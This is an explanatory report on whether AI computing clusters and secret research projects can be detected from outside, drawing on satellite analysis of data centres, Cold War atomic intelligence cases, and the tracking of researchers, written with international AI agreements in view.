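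American officials could learn a good deal from the licence applications about who rents foreign computing power and how much, much as China learns about its customers' plans from its rare-earth licences. But operators have to apply only if they know who is behind a customer, and a company registered in Singapore may not disclose that its parent is in Shanghai. The threshold also applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so several unconnected operators could each rent a modest amount to the same customer without any of them knowing the total. Splitting the work would make it harder to train one very large model, but would be much less of a problem for someone running many small experiments.

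## Can computing clusters and other large research sites be found from outside?

Outsiders can usually find a large computing cluster if its owner isn't hiding it, because the equipment that powers and cools the chips is big enough to see in satellite images. A cluster of a few hundred chips is much harder to find, since the building that houses it can look like any other commercial building. Analysts who find a cluster still know very little about the experiments its owner is running.

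CIA analysts faced similar problems in the 1950s when they tried to locate Soviet atomic plants and estimate their output. Lowenhaupt, who had followed the Bitterfeld calcium, later described both tasks.

### Photographing Tomsk

In August 1957, American U-2 spy planes photographed atomic sites in Siberia and Central Asia. The camera took its best pictures in a band five miles wide, and Tomsk, the main atomic target, was so far away that the pilot would have no time to search for the plant. Analysts wanted the flights because they knew little about the region, but they had to locate a site before a plane could photograph it.

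In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls that his useful evidence on Tomsk consisted of three reports and a fur hat. Two of the reports were vague, one of them from a man with a very poor memory. The third came from a German prisoner of war who had worked as a tailor north of the city. In 1949 he had seen about 12,000 prisoners working in a fenced-off area, and his supervisor had told him it would be an atomic energy plant. The hat, which had belonged to someone who had recently lived in Tomsk, carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. Lowenhaupt centred the target on the tailor's location, which proved correct. Photographs of the site showed a complex of about 40 square miles, with reactors, uranium-enrichment buildings and a 400-megawatt power station.

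Good photographs answered fewer of Lowenhaupt's questions than he had expected. Soviet engineers had designed their plants from scratch, so American interpreters needed months to work out what the unfamiliar buildings were for. The pictures also couldn't show how long each part had been running, which the analysts needed to know to estimate production. In 1958, a defector who had worked at the site as a construction soldier supplied many of the dates. At Krasnoyarsk, another atomic site, clouds hid the whole site.

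The same series of flights did produce one unplanned discovery. While flying between other targets, a plane photographed a modern town of 20,000 people, unknown to American analysts, on the shore of Lake Balkhash. It turned out to be the headquarters of an antimissile test range.

### Reading a power network from a magazine

Estimating a plant's production was a separate problem. At Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals, the Soviets enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, a process whose output is proportional to the electricity it uses. An analyst who knew the plant's power supply could therefore estimate how much enriched uranium it made.

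Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, did this using a photograph in the July 1958 issue of Ogonyok, a Soviet picture weekly. The photograph showed the control room for the Urals power network, with a wall diagram of the region's power stations, substations and main transmission lines. Censors had covered the names and meters but left the pattern of connections.

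Reeves recognised one long panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because he had seen the same arrangement of lines in a Soviet trade journal. Two other panels seemed to have five and eight marks for generators, the same numbers British visitors had counted at two power stations in 1957. He worked outwards from these, using 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken by balloons that had drifted across the country.

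The lines Reeves most needed were outside the picture. A Soviet anniversary book gave 102 miles as the length of one of them, which supposedly ran from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Verkh Neyvinsk rather than Sverdlovsk.

In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high. The work took an expert eight months, and the magazine supplied only the framework. Most of the answer came from published distances, dates and generator counts, none of which revealed much by itself.

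Satellites soon let analysts follow the network as it grew. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes a high-voltage line that aircraft had photographed near a substation early in its construction. Later satellite pictures showed the line apparently continuing south-west. Cloud still obstructed the view, and one place of interest was barely visible through a gap.

### What a data centre looks like from above

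Like a diffusion plant, a data centre uses a great deal of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The first is cooling equipment, in rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The second is rows of backup generators, usually diesel, alongside the building. The third is a nearby substation. In the United States, the substation is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables on it, while in China a plain building often covers it.

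A building's style is a poor guide to its purpose. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre that looks like a European town, with a clock tower and a many-arched bridge. A visitor might guess what it is from its low, constant hum.

Analysts can follow construction with free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts have to buy pictures with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that, before the roof goes on, the foundations may show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install.

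Electricity use is another sign, because a data centre, unlike most commercial buildings, draws nearly the same power day and night. The local utility can see this in its records, but a foreign analyst would need the utility's cooperation. Aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady load doesn't by itself identify a computing cluster.

Heat can help show whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI sometimes checks this with thermal video from drones. The Federation of American Scientists treats thermal satellite images as a subject for future research. However, HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish details of about 3.5 metres and would probably show useful differences between parts of a site.

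Epoch AI usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. It rarely starts by searching pictures of a whole country. For example, a New York Times report alerted its researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched Madison County for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings, and confirmed the owner by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. The newspaper report provided the first lead, as Lowenhaupt's tailor had. Researchers also find sites by accident, as the U-2 did at Lake Balkhash. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they found an Amazon one and a Microsoft one.

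Permits can provide details that the pictures don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may give the number and capacity of the generators, the owner and even blueprints. Permits are much less useful in countries that don't publish them. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of its coverage of the world's AI computing power had risen slightly, to 46%, but the 90% interval ran from 30% to 79%, so its researchers are unsure even how much they have missed.

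### From fans to chips

To estimate a site's computing power, Epoch AI first works out how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. Its model uses the type of unit, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space, and is based on the specifications of hundreds of products. The next step is to estimate the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computers:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

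The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow stated in a permit gives almost the same figure. The model isn't always this accurate, and Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

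The larger errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design is, for now, an important exception to the rule that a large cluster has visible cooling. It has no obvious fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

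Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much the method can reveal in a country that publishes less. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so they probably house ordinary servers. Four buildings in the other zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Cottier and Bye judged that three of these were running, partly because vapour had appeared above a cooling tower and some fans had coloured ghosts in the satellite pictures. A satellite may record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade appears in several places.

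These signs matter because a finished building may not be operating yet. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one building was structurally complete in February 2025 except for some cooling towers, but showed no convincing signs of operation until May 2026. An analyst who counted finished buildings would have credited Huawei with the building's computing power more than a year too early.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They did not see the chips, so they inferred the models from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported rate for the area. The estimate is too rough to rank Horinger among China's largest sites, but good enough for their comparison with the United States. Colossus 2 in Tennessee,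 the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even if the true figure for Horinger were 141,000, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much.

### When the pictures contradict the company

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite pictures with what companies said about two sites. In October 2024 Khazna, a data centre company in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman and said it had broken ground. A picture from the day before the announcement supports this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But on 3 April the builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in late August.

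Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its opening date is harder to excuse. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later it said the first phase would be finished in December 2026. The pictures are consistent with the later date.

Local people were worried about pollution from gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but in April 2025 photographs from an aircraft hired by campaigners showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and by October a satellite picture showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines it was by then allowed.

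The Federation also used the pictures to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had said that one substation would provide 150 megawatts, and another was about the same size, so it probably provided about 150 as well. The utility's later statements confirmed this. Like Reeves, the analyst needed a published number to make an estimate from the pictures.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported a similar mismatch at Colossus 2, where satellite pictures suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling, too little for the capacity the company claimed. The site has grown since.

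These comparisons help forecast how fast AI companies will expand, because an announced opening date may be more than a year too early. They are weaker evidence that secret sites can be found, because Khazna had good reason to publicize its site and exaggerate its progress. The turbines are a better test, since xAI had installed more than its permits allowed, but the campaigners already knew where to send the aircraft.

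### How small can a cluster be?

In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies images by whether they show a data centre. Its results are the main public evidence on how small a detectable site can be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Those four were the only sites below 10 megawatts in the sample, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

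The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres from satellite pictures alone, because the buildings may look too generic, and it considers automated searches mostly conceptual so far. Clymer's result doesn't settle the question, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a whole country, where even a low rate of false alarms would produce a long list of factories and warehouses.

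Koopmanschap and Barten work down from clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents to clusters of 100, allowing about a kilowatt for each.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider can still notice | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large campus with its own substation, generators and cooling | – |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | The large campus |
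| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | The cooling towers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | The chillers |

The world's largest computing cluster in September 2024 had 100,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. The size of the largest cluster has since doubled about every seven months, so the leading companies' sites are becoming easier to see.

A cluster of 10,000 computers fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In an American survey, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. If nearly all clusters of this size have towers, a small building with a cluster is about 33 times as likely to have one as a small building without. Electricity use is less distinctive, because the world probably had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts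 in 2023, and many factories use as much.

At 1,000, the owner can use air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. Koopmanschap and Barten call a chiller on a small commercial building unremarkable, but by their own figures only 3% of American commercial buildings have central chillers. A chiller is therefore probably still a clue, though 3% of a country's commercial buildings is far too many to inspect.

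A cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings, so finding such units at a site multiplies the odds that it holds a cluster by at most 2.3. The cluster uses about 100 kilowatts, similar to millions of American businesses.

The steps also depend on which chips the cluster uses. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume. A Chinese cluster with Huawei's current chips should therefore be easier to find than an equally capable cluster of H100s. More efficient chips would make it harder to find.

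All these estimates assume the owner isn't hiding anything. Hiding a cluster lowers the chance of detection at every size, though by how much is very uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden clusters between 10,000 and 100,000. Combining independent methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Clusters of these sizes also have more employees who might report them.

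### If dangerous research needs fewer chips

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing. Developers are also learning to train a model across several sites with slow connections between them, so each site can be small. Critics of satellite monitoring can therefore argue that finding the largest clusters will no longer be enough, because smaller ones will matter too.

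How serious this is depends on what the monitors are trying to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would forbid training a model with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Two set the limit at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴.

At full speed, 100,000 H100s would reach the highest limit, 10²⁷, in about 58 days, and 100 would reach the lowest, 10²⁴, in the same time. Real training is slower, but the thousandfold difference in chips remains. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing the highest limit but almost not at all in enforcing the lowest. Even at the highest limit, an owner could use a tenth as many chips for ten times as long.

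Some useful work already needs far fewer chips. The Defiant's *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (2026) reported that researchers had trained a model for interpreting satellite pictures on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. No satellite could pick out a cluster that small. CNBC linked the model to a satellite that Iran had reportedly used to watch American bases, though the available records don't establish that Iran used the model for this.

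Koopmanschap and Barten reply that monitors can follow the chips rather than search for the buildings. The chips come from a few factories whether a cluster has 100 of them or 100,000, so a record that begins at the factory can cover clusters of any size. Making advanced chips is too complex for secret factories to be a realistic alternative yet. Even if simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory would be larger than the cluster it supplied.

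This is a good answer for chips that companies have yet to make, but someone still has to find the chips already sold or persuade their owners to declare them. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, today's chips would provide 38% of the world's computing power after one year and 15% after two. But their number, which determines what a hidden cluster could do, would hardly fall. The answer also covers only specialised AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether ordinary consumer graphics cards could do the same work.

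### From the building to the experiment

Observers can learn a good deal about some experiments from the buildings that house them. In January 2025, Gerry Doyle of Reuters reported that China appeared to be building a large laser fusion centre at Mianyang, in Sichuan. Satellite pictures showed four outlying arms to house the lasers and a central bay for the target chamber, where the beams would fuse hydrogen. Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the American organisation CNA, noticed that the layout resembled that of the National Ignition Facility in California and estimated that the experiment bay was about 50% larger than the American one.

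Hardly any other experiment needs a building of this shape, so the layout was strong evidence of laser fusion. It was much weaker evidence of the purpose, because the same four-armed building could be used to study fusion as a source of energy or to help design nuclear weapons. The machine is useful to weapons designers because its fuel briefly reaches conditions like those inside an exploding bomb. Paddison notes in *China is building a giant laser* that analysts had watched the site for years and that a US official had included it in a set of pictures of possible Chinese nuclear sites in 2020, so the official evidently suspected a link with weapons.

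An AI cluster shows outside observers less, because its owner can change the experiment without changing the building. The heavy network traffic that distinguishes a large training run stays inside the building. The user can also change, because owners rent out chips. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, which an analyst could not learn by counting the site's cooling towers.

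Knowing the power supply also helps analysts less with a computing cluster than it did in the Urals. They can use it to estimate how many calculations the cluster performs, but the same number may produce an important discovery or a failed model.

Even experts need inside information to judge how fast a laboratory's research is moving. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

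The internal evidence in such assessments has little to do with buildings. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on private tests of how well models did AI research, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how company staff used the models.

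## What do the movements of researchers reveal?

When specialists change jobs, move house or stop publishing, outsiders can sometimes work out what kind of project has hired them and even where it is, but seldom how far it has progressed. A scientist's career is still often a better clue to an experiment than the building that houses it, because employers hire scientists for their expertise.

Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. A chemist may read a good description of how to cast uranium metal and still ruin batch after batch. A government in a hurry therefore looks for people who have already done the work, preferably a whole team. When Nikolaus Riehl, Germany's expert on uranium metal, left for the Soviet Union in 1945, six people who had made the metal with him went too.

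The mix of specialists a state hires is more informative than any one of them. A physical chemist might be taking a job at a fertiliser plant. But a state that hires physical chemists together with a uranium metallurgist, a reactor physicist and a radiation biologist is almost certainly starting a nuclear project, though it could be for power or weapons. According to *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of early American atomic intelligence, the abilities of a country's scientists first became a key subject for intelligence services because of the atomic bomb.

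Finding no suspicious hiring is weaker evidence than finding some, because a country can copy a weapon without hiring the people who designed it. The first Soviet bomb largely copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on, and no American engineers went to Russia to build it. The Soviet Union already had a strong community of physicists who could use what the spies sent, as the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*.

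### Letters from the Black Sea

At the end of the war, American and British forces interned ten leading German nuclear scientists near London, and later released them on terms meant to keep them out of Soviet hands. Others had already gone to the Soviet side. Four days after Hiroshima, London reported that Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had discovered how to separate isotopes by gaseous diffusion, had flown to Moscow a month earlier. The chemist Adolf Thiessen was in a Soviet camp with eighteen colleagues, waiting for transport.

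The Soviets were recruiting hundreds of Germans for many different programmes, so a single departure revealed little. Lowenhaupt recalls that by the end of 1945 analysts had identified well over a hundred technicians recruited for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists. The analysts knew the leaders' specialities but not what each group would do or where.

Western intelligence services found their best source by accident. Germans working in the Soviet Union wrote home, and the services intercepted their letters. In early 1947, four scientists who had gone to the Soviet Union for job interviews returned and defected. One of them, Adolf Krebs, described what most of the German groups there were doing. Soviet officials then strictly censored the mail and gave every letter the same return address, a post box in Moscow.

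In 1951, British analysts were looking for a group of radiation biologists under Hans Born, who had left Elektrostal, the uranium town near Moscow, three years earlier. Censors let the group write about the weather in their letters, so the analysts compared these descriptions with Soviet weather charts for the same days and shaded the areas that matched. After about a dozen maps, only a stretch of the Urals on either side of Sverdlovsk matched on every one.

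A man named Rintelen had also described his journey to join the group. He spent a day in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, and two days later reached a large town. The next evening he travelled five more hours by train, then two by bus. The analysts found from timetables that, if the large town was Sverdlovsk, he could have caught most of the onward trains on the day he arrived. Of the trains that would have made him wait until the next day, the best match was an afternoon train to Kyshtym, five hours to the south.

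The argument for Kyshtym had weak points. The train left at 2:20 in the afternoon, so the analysts had to suppose that an afternoon departure in midwinter had felt like an evening one. The weather maps also slightly favoured the area north of Sverdlovsk. But Kyshtym was near the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, and radiation biologists would be useful there.

Analysts located a group of reactor physicists led by Heinz Pose in much the same way. The letters mentioned a train journey of two and a half hours from Moscow, good swimming in a river, a hospital 15 kilometres away and return trains at awkward times. About ten places were the right distance by rail, but only Obnino matched the other details. In August 1953 an attaché photographed the site from a railway bridge, and the pictures showed a chimney almost 210 feet high, of a kind reactors usually need. The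 next year the Soviets announced that the world's first atomic power station was operating there.

By 1954 most of the scientists were using a post box in Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, but analysts had only the postmarks as evidence that they lived there. Then Verena Weber wrote to her aunt about an eclipse that had covered 97% of the sun between half past four and half past six. The US Naval Observatory calculated almost the same coverage and times for Sukhumi.

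### Checking the answers

Prisoners of war who had worked with the scientists began to return in 1954, and the scientists came back to East Germany in April 1955. Their accounts gave the analysts a rare chance to check their own work. They confirmed that Born's group had been near Kyshtym and Pose's at Obnino, and showed how well a scientist's past had predicted his Soviet job.

| Group leader | Known in Germany for | Group's work in the Soviet Union |
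|---|---|---|
| Riehl | Making uranium metal | Making uranium metal |
| Hertz | Separating isotopes by diffusion | Separating isotopes, partly by diffusion |
| Manfred von Ardenne | Building cyclotrons | Separating isotopes with electromagnets |
| Born | Radiation biology | Radiation biology |
| Pose | Reactor physics | Reactor design |
| Thiessen | Physical chemistry | Porous barriers for gaseous diffusion |
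| Max Vollmer | Physical chemistry | Making heavy water |

The leader's record was a good guide in the first five cases, but not for the two physical chemists, whose skills had many uses. The analysts were surprised to learn that Vollmer was working on heavy water.

The larger problem was that analysts were following the people who wrote to Germany, and these people weren't running the Soviet project. Pose's group tried and failed to design a reactor using beryllium oxide, while Soviet scientists in Moscow succeeded with both graphite and heavy water. Following the Germans probably also strengthened the analysts' mistaken belief in a heavy-water reactor, because at least two German groups were working on producing heavy water.

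The analysts also could not find the main uranium-enrichment plant this way. Several returning prisoners knew that German scientists had visited it, but they had only heard it called "Kefirstadt", after the favourite local drink. The analysts thought the most likely site was Nizhnyaya Tura, but the plant was actually at Verkh Neyvinsk. Charles Reeves later worked out its power supply from a magazine photograph.

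The best information came from talking to the Germans, though tracking them showed which ones were worth talking to. Hertz, von Ardenne, Vollmer and Pose ignored Western approaches. Riehl defected as soon as he learned that he couldn't keep the money from his Stalin Prize. Lowenhaupt thought that without the Germans' accounts, analysts could not have understood the later U-2 photographs of Soviet enrichment and uranium-metal plants. That was a considerable success, but it took ten years. The early results helped sooner by encouraging the US Air Force to start watching for a Soviet test well before anyone expected one.

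### Telephone numbers and travelling buyers

The CIA's biographical staff used the 1951 Moscow telephone book to trace Soviet scientists. They re-sorted the whole book by number and by street. A 1944 newspaper clipping gave an address for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences", and the book listed several hundred people under the three telephone numbers at that address. They included Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, and Isaac Kikoin, whom a defector had linked to isotope separation. The analysts concluded that the laboratory was working on both reactors and enrichment.

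This concentration of people was as informative as a concentration of equipment. No single entry in the book was secret or even interesting, and the list became useful only after somebody did the tedious work of sorting it.

A purchasing officer's career can be as revealing as a scientist's. In 1945 and 1946 a Lieutenant Colonel Sidenko worked in the Berlin office that handled the German atomic scientists' mail. In December 1946 a P. M. Sidenko, presumably the same man, joined Amtorg in New York. American analysts therefore examined his and his colleagues' purchases closely. They identified about $3 million of goods apparently meant for the atomic programme, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Without Sidenko's history, analysts might have taken many of these orders for ordinary industrial purchases.

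### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb from what scientists had stopped publishing. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. By 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Soviet forces. According to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography from Scientific Russia, he came across some recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their governments had classified the research.

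His own discovery had also received no response. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that the lack of an American response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flerov first wrote to Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. It isn't clear whether Stalin saw the letter.

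Flerov was right, and his best evidence was that one subject had vanished soon after it had excited physicists everywhere. A thinner journal was poor evidence of a bomb project, because physicists were doing many kinds of war work and American scientific bodies had publicly announced voluntary censorship of all scientific publications. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new, nonsecret research that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. Flerov also knew the field well enough to expect a reply to his paper, as most readers of the same journals would not have.

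The silence extended to newspapers. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017) found that after Pearl Harbor the phrase "uranium atom" disappeared from the *New York Times* until 1944, except in one review of the year. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship sent a confidential note to about 13,000 newspapers and every radio station, asking them not to mention atomic energy, heavy water, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium. A spy who obtained a copy would have learned which subjects mattered to the Americans. The secrecy continued after the war, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement asking for the release of scientific work withheld from publication.

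Flerov's letter did not start the Soviet project. A Soviet agent had already obtained the British MAUD report, which concluded that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow in October 1941, but the police chief Lavrentiy Beria suspected a trap and nothing happened. Stalin signed an order to investigate a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, after Moscow had received information about German work by another route. The missing papers might have made the British report more believable, because they were evidence from a separate source, but they couldn't have shown how much uranium a bomb needed or how long it would take to build.

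### The editor and the post box

John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is supposed to have detected the Manhattan Project from his subscription list. According to the story, so many readers changed their address to a post box in Santa Fe that he realised physicists were gathering in New Mexico. In some versions, he kept a map with a pin for each subscriber.

The evidence for this story is poor. A writer asked other enthusiasts for a source in *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, and nobody could find one. The two main articles on the magazine's wartime trouble with the government, both based on released official files, leave the story out. Campbell didn't mention it when the *New Yorker* interviewed him in August 1945 about atomic war. Someone writing a book about him thought it was apocryphal. The nearest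 support comes from 1949, when magazines mentioned how well *Astounding* sold at Oak Ridge, the uranium-enrichment town in Tennessee. Campbell or somebody else may have embellished a true boast about his readers.

Campbell didn't need the subscription list to know about uranium research. In August 1943 he wrote to the writer Cleve Cartmill that researchers had already separated uranium-235 in quantities "measured in pounds", and he helped Cartmill turn this into a story about a bomb. When a counter-intelligence agent asked about the story in March 1944, Campbell explained that the science had been public for years.

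A better-documented success came that same month, when John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* returned from a holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos, directed by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The local people he met had heard explosions and seen the fences, and they guessed that the site was working on poison gas, new explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, points out that an informed reader could have learned much more from the director's name, because it suggested theoretical physics. The army's security officer at Los Alamos thought that Raper had simply combined local gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. The Axis powers seem to have done nothing with the article.

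### Counting papers and careers

Databases of publications now let an analyst do Flerov's kind of search for a whole field. The analyst usually starts with a few people known to have a critical skill. Their co-authors probably share some of it, and the co-authors' other papers lead to further names. The analyst then looks for changes, such as several people moving to the same employer, missing a conference they attend every year, or no longer publishing.

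Recruits to a secret project are hard to identify by their silence because scientists stop publishing all the time. Suppose 2,000 people publish regularly in a field and 8% of them, or 160, stop in an ordinary year because they retire, fall ill, become managers or join a company. If a secret project recruits 20 others and stops them all from publishing, the analyst has a list of 180 names, and eight out of nine have no connection to the project.

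A group that stops publishing together gives a stronger signal than one researcher who stops. If six members of an eight-person team stopped publishing in the same year, separate personal decisions would be a very unlikely explanation. But the team might have lost its grant, or a drug company might have hired all six. To find out what happened to the team, the analyst needs job records or a conversation with a former colleague.

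Scientists on secret projects may also keep publishing. In 1947 and 1948 the Soviet chemist Dmitriy Petrov published papers on "skeleton catalysts". A defector who had worked for him later described how Petrov's institute made porous metal membranes for enriching uranium. The method matched the one in the papers, and the pore size was about right. A count of Petrov's publications would not have revealed this work, and analysts could connect the papers to uranium enrichment only after the defector had described the membranes.

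Before acting on such a list, its users should know how often the same method has picked out innocent people and how many real projects it has missed. Neither number can be estimated from Flerov's success, because people remember him for being right and have no reason to remember physicists who noticed a gap in the journals and drew the wrong conclusion.

In AI, a lack of papers is an even weaker clue, because companies routinely keep their best methods from competitors. Conference absences have also become harder to interpret. China has limited foreign travel by some of its leading AI researchers, so an analyst can infer from their absence that the government values them, but not which of them has joined a particular project. Job changes are easier to follow, since many researchers announce them.

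### When the researchers have AI

Headcount is also becoming a poorer measure of how much research an AI laboratory can do. If a typical researcher there used $2,000 of AI a day, that would come to $500,000 over a year of 250 working days, as much as a very good salary. Spending doesn't show how much useful research comes out, but the laboratory could expand its work a great deal this way without hiring anyone an analyst might notice. The growth would appear in the cloud company's records of computing use.

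Researchers' specialities still help analysts guess what a laboratory is trying to do, as long as people choose the experiments. Missing skills have lost more of their value as evidence of what a laboratory can't do. In the 1940s, a state without anyone who could make uranium metal had a serious problem. An AI laboratory that lacks a particular specialist may now be able to get much of the same help from a model, so the gap is less reassuring.

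Some people who draft AI treaty proposals still want to monitor where researchers work. If a treaty banned a line of research, its specialists would need other jobs, and an inspector with employment records could notice if twenty of them joined the same obscure company. This might expose a project whose computing cluster was too small to find by satellite. Inspectors could also use the records to decide whom to interview. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on tracking chips, but they think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work and can check many kinds of claim. This fits the earlier cases, in which an insider usually answered questions that the outside evidence had left open.

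### What tracking does to the people tracked

Tracking scientists, unlike tracking chips or calcium, can harm those being tracked, because a wrong inference can end a career. In the United States, the debate is mostly about research security, the rules meant to protect federally funded science from foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes requirements to disclose foreign ties, bans on joining certain foreign recruitment programmes, and duties for agencies to assess the risks.

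The best-known enforcement campaign was the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022. It targeted economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding links to China, and later dropped several of those cases. Many scientists of Chinese descent came to fear that ordinary contact with colleagues in China would make them suspects.

Wagner and Simon (2026) argue in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* that such suspicion has become widespread, and that co-authorship "is treated as equivalent to capability transfer". Their paper was published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy. They report a sharp fall in US–China scientific collaboration since 2017, even in fields far from military use. The China Initiative can't be the only cause, because the fall began before the initiative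 did.

Defenders of the rules reply that the threat is real and the rules are narrower than critics suggest. Foreign governments, above all China's, have used recruitment programmes to gain access to American research, and some Chinese partners have not shared data as freely as they received it. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health set up a working group on foreign influence after finding violations of its policies. The rules also leave scientists free to publish. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of government-funded basic and applied research should stay open unless officials classify them, and the newer rules deal with researchers' relationships and conduct instead. In 2024 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that the directive's principles were still valid.

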